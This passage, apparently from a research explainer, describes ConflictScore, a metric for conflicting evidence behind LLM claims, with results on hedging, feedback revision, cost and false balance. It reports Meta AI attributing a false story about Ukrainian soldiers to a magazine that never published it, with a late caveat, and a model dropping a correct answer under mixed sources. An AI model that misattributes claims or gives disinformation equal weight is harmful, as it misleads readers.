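If four of an answer's six claims have documents both for and against them, the conflict count is 0.67. A claim with three documents for it and one against has a ratio of 0.25. Lower scores are better. A document that supports part of a claim counts as support, so "vaccination is recommended, except for people with certain allergies" can score well where "everyone should get vaccinated" does not. On 2,293 test cases, the method was 93% accurate at detecting whether documents conflicted.

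Telling models to acknowledge disagreement hardly improved their scores. On 100 reports about contested topics, GPT-5.4 Mini's conflict count fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with a brief instruction to hedge, and to 0.502 with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 0.539 to 0.558. Part of this may be a fault in the measure, because ConflictScore may split a sentence like "A found a benefit; B found none" into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted, even though such a sentence is a good way to show disagreement.

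The measure was more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues gave four models ten web pages for each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They compared the models' ordinary answers, answers the models gave when told to attend to the evidence, and answers they revised after seeing the conflicts in their first attempts.

| Model | Ordinary answer | With instruction | Revised after feedback |
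|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Where the method found a conflict, revision corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. The feedback showed that its sources disagreed but not which ones to believe, and the model changed its answer because several pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

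Comparing every claim with every page is also slow. Checking an answer with 20 claims against ten pages takes 200 comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to process the 2,293 test cases.

A more serious problem is false balance. ConflictScore gives a conspiracy website and a health agency equal weight, so a single bad page can turn a settled matter into a conflict. Similarly, Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports".

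The position of a warning also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but that readers may have to scroll through a lot of disinformation to reach them.
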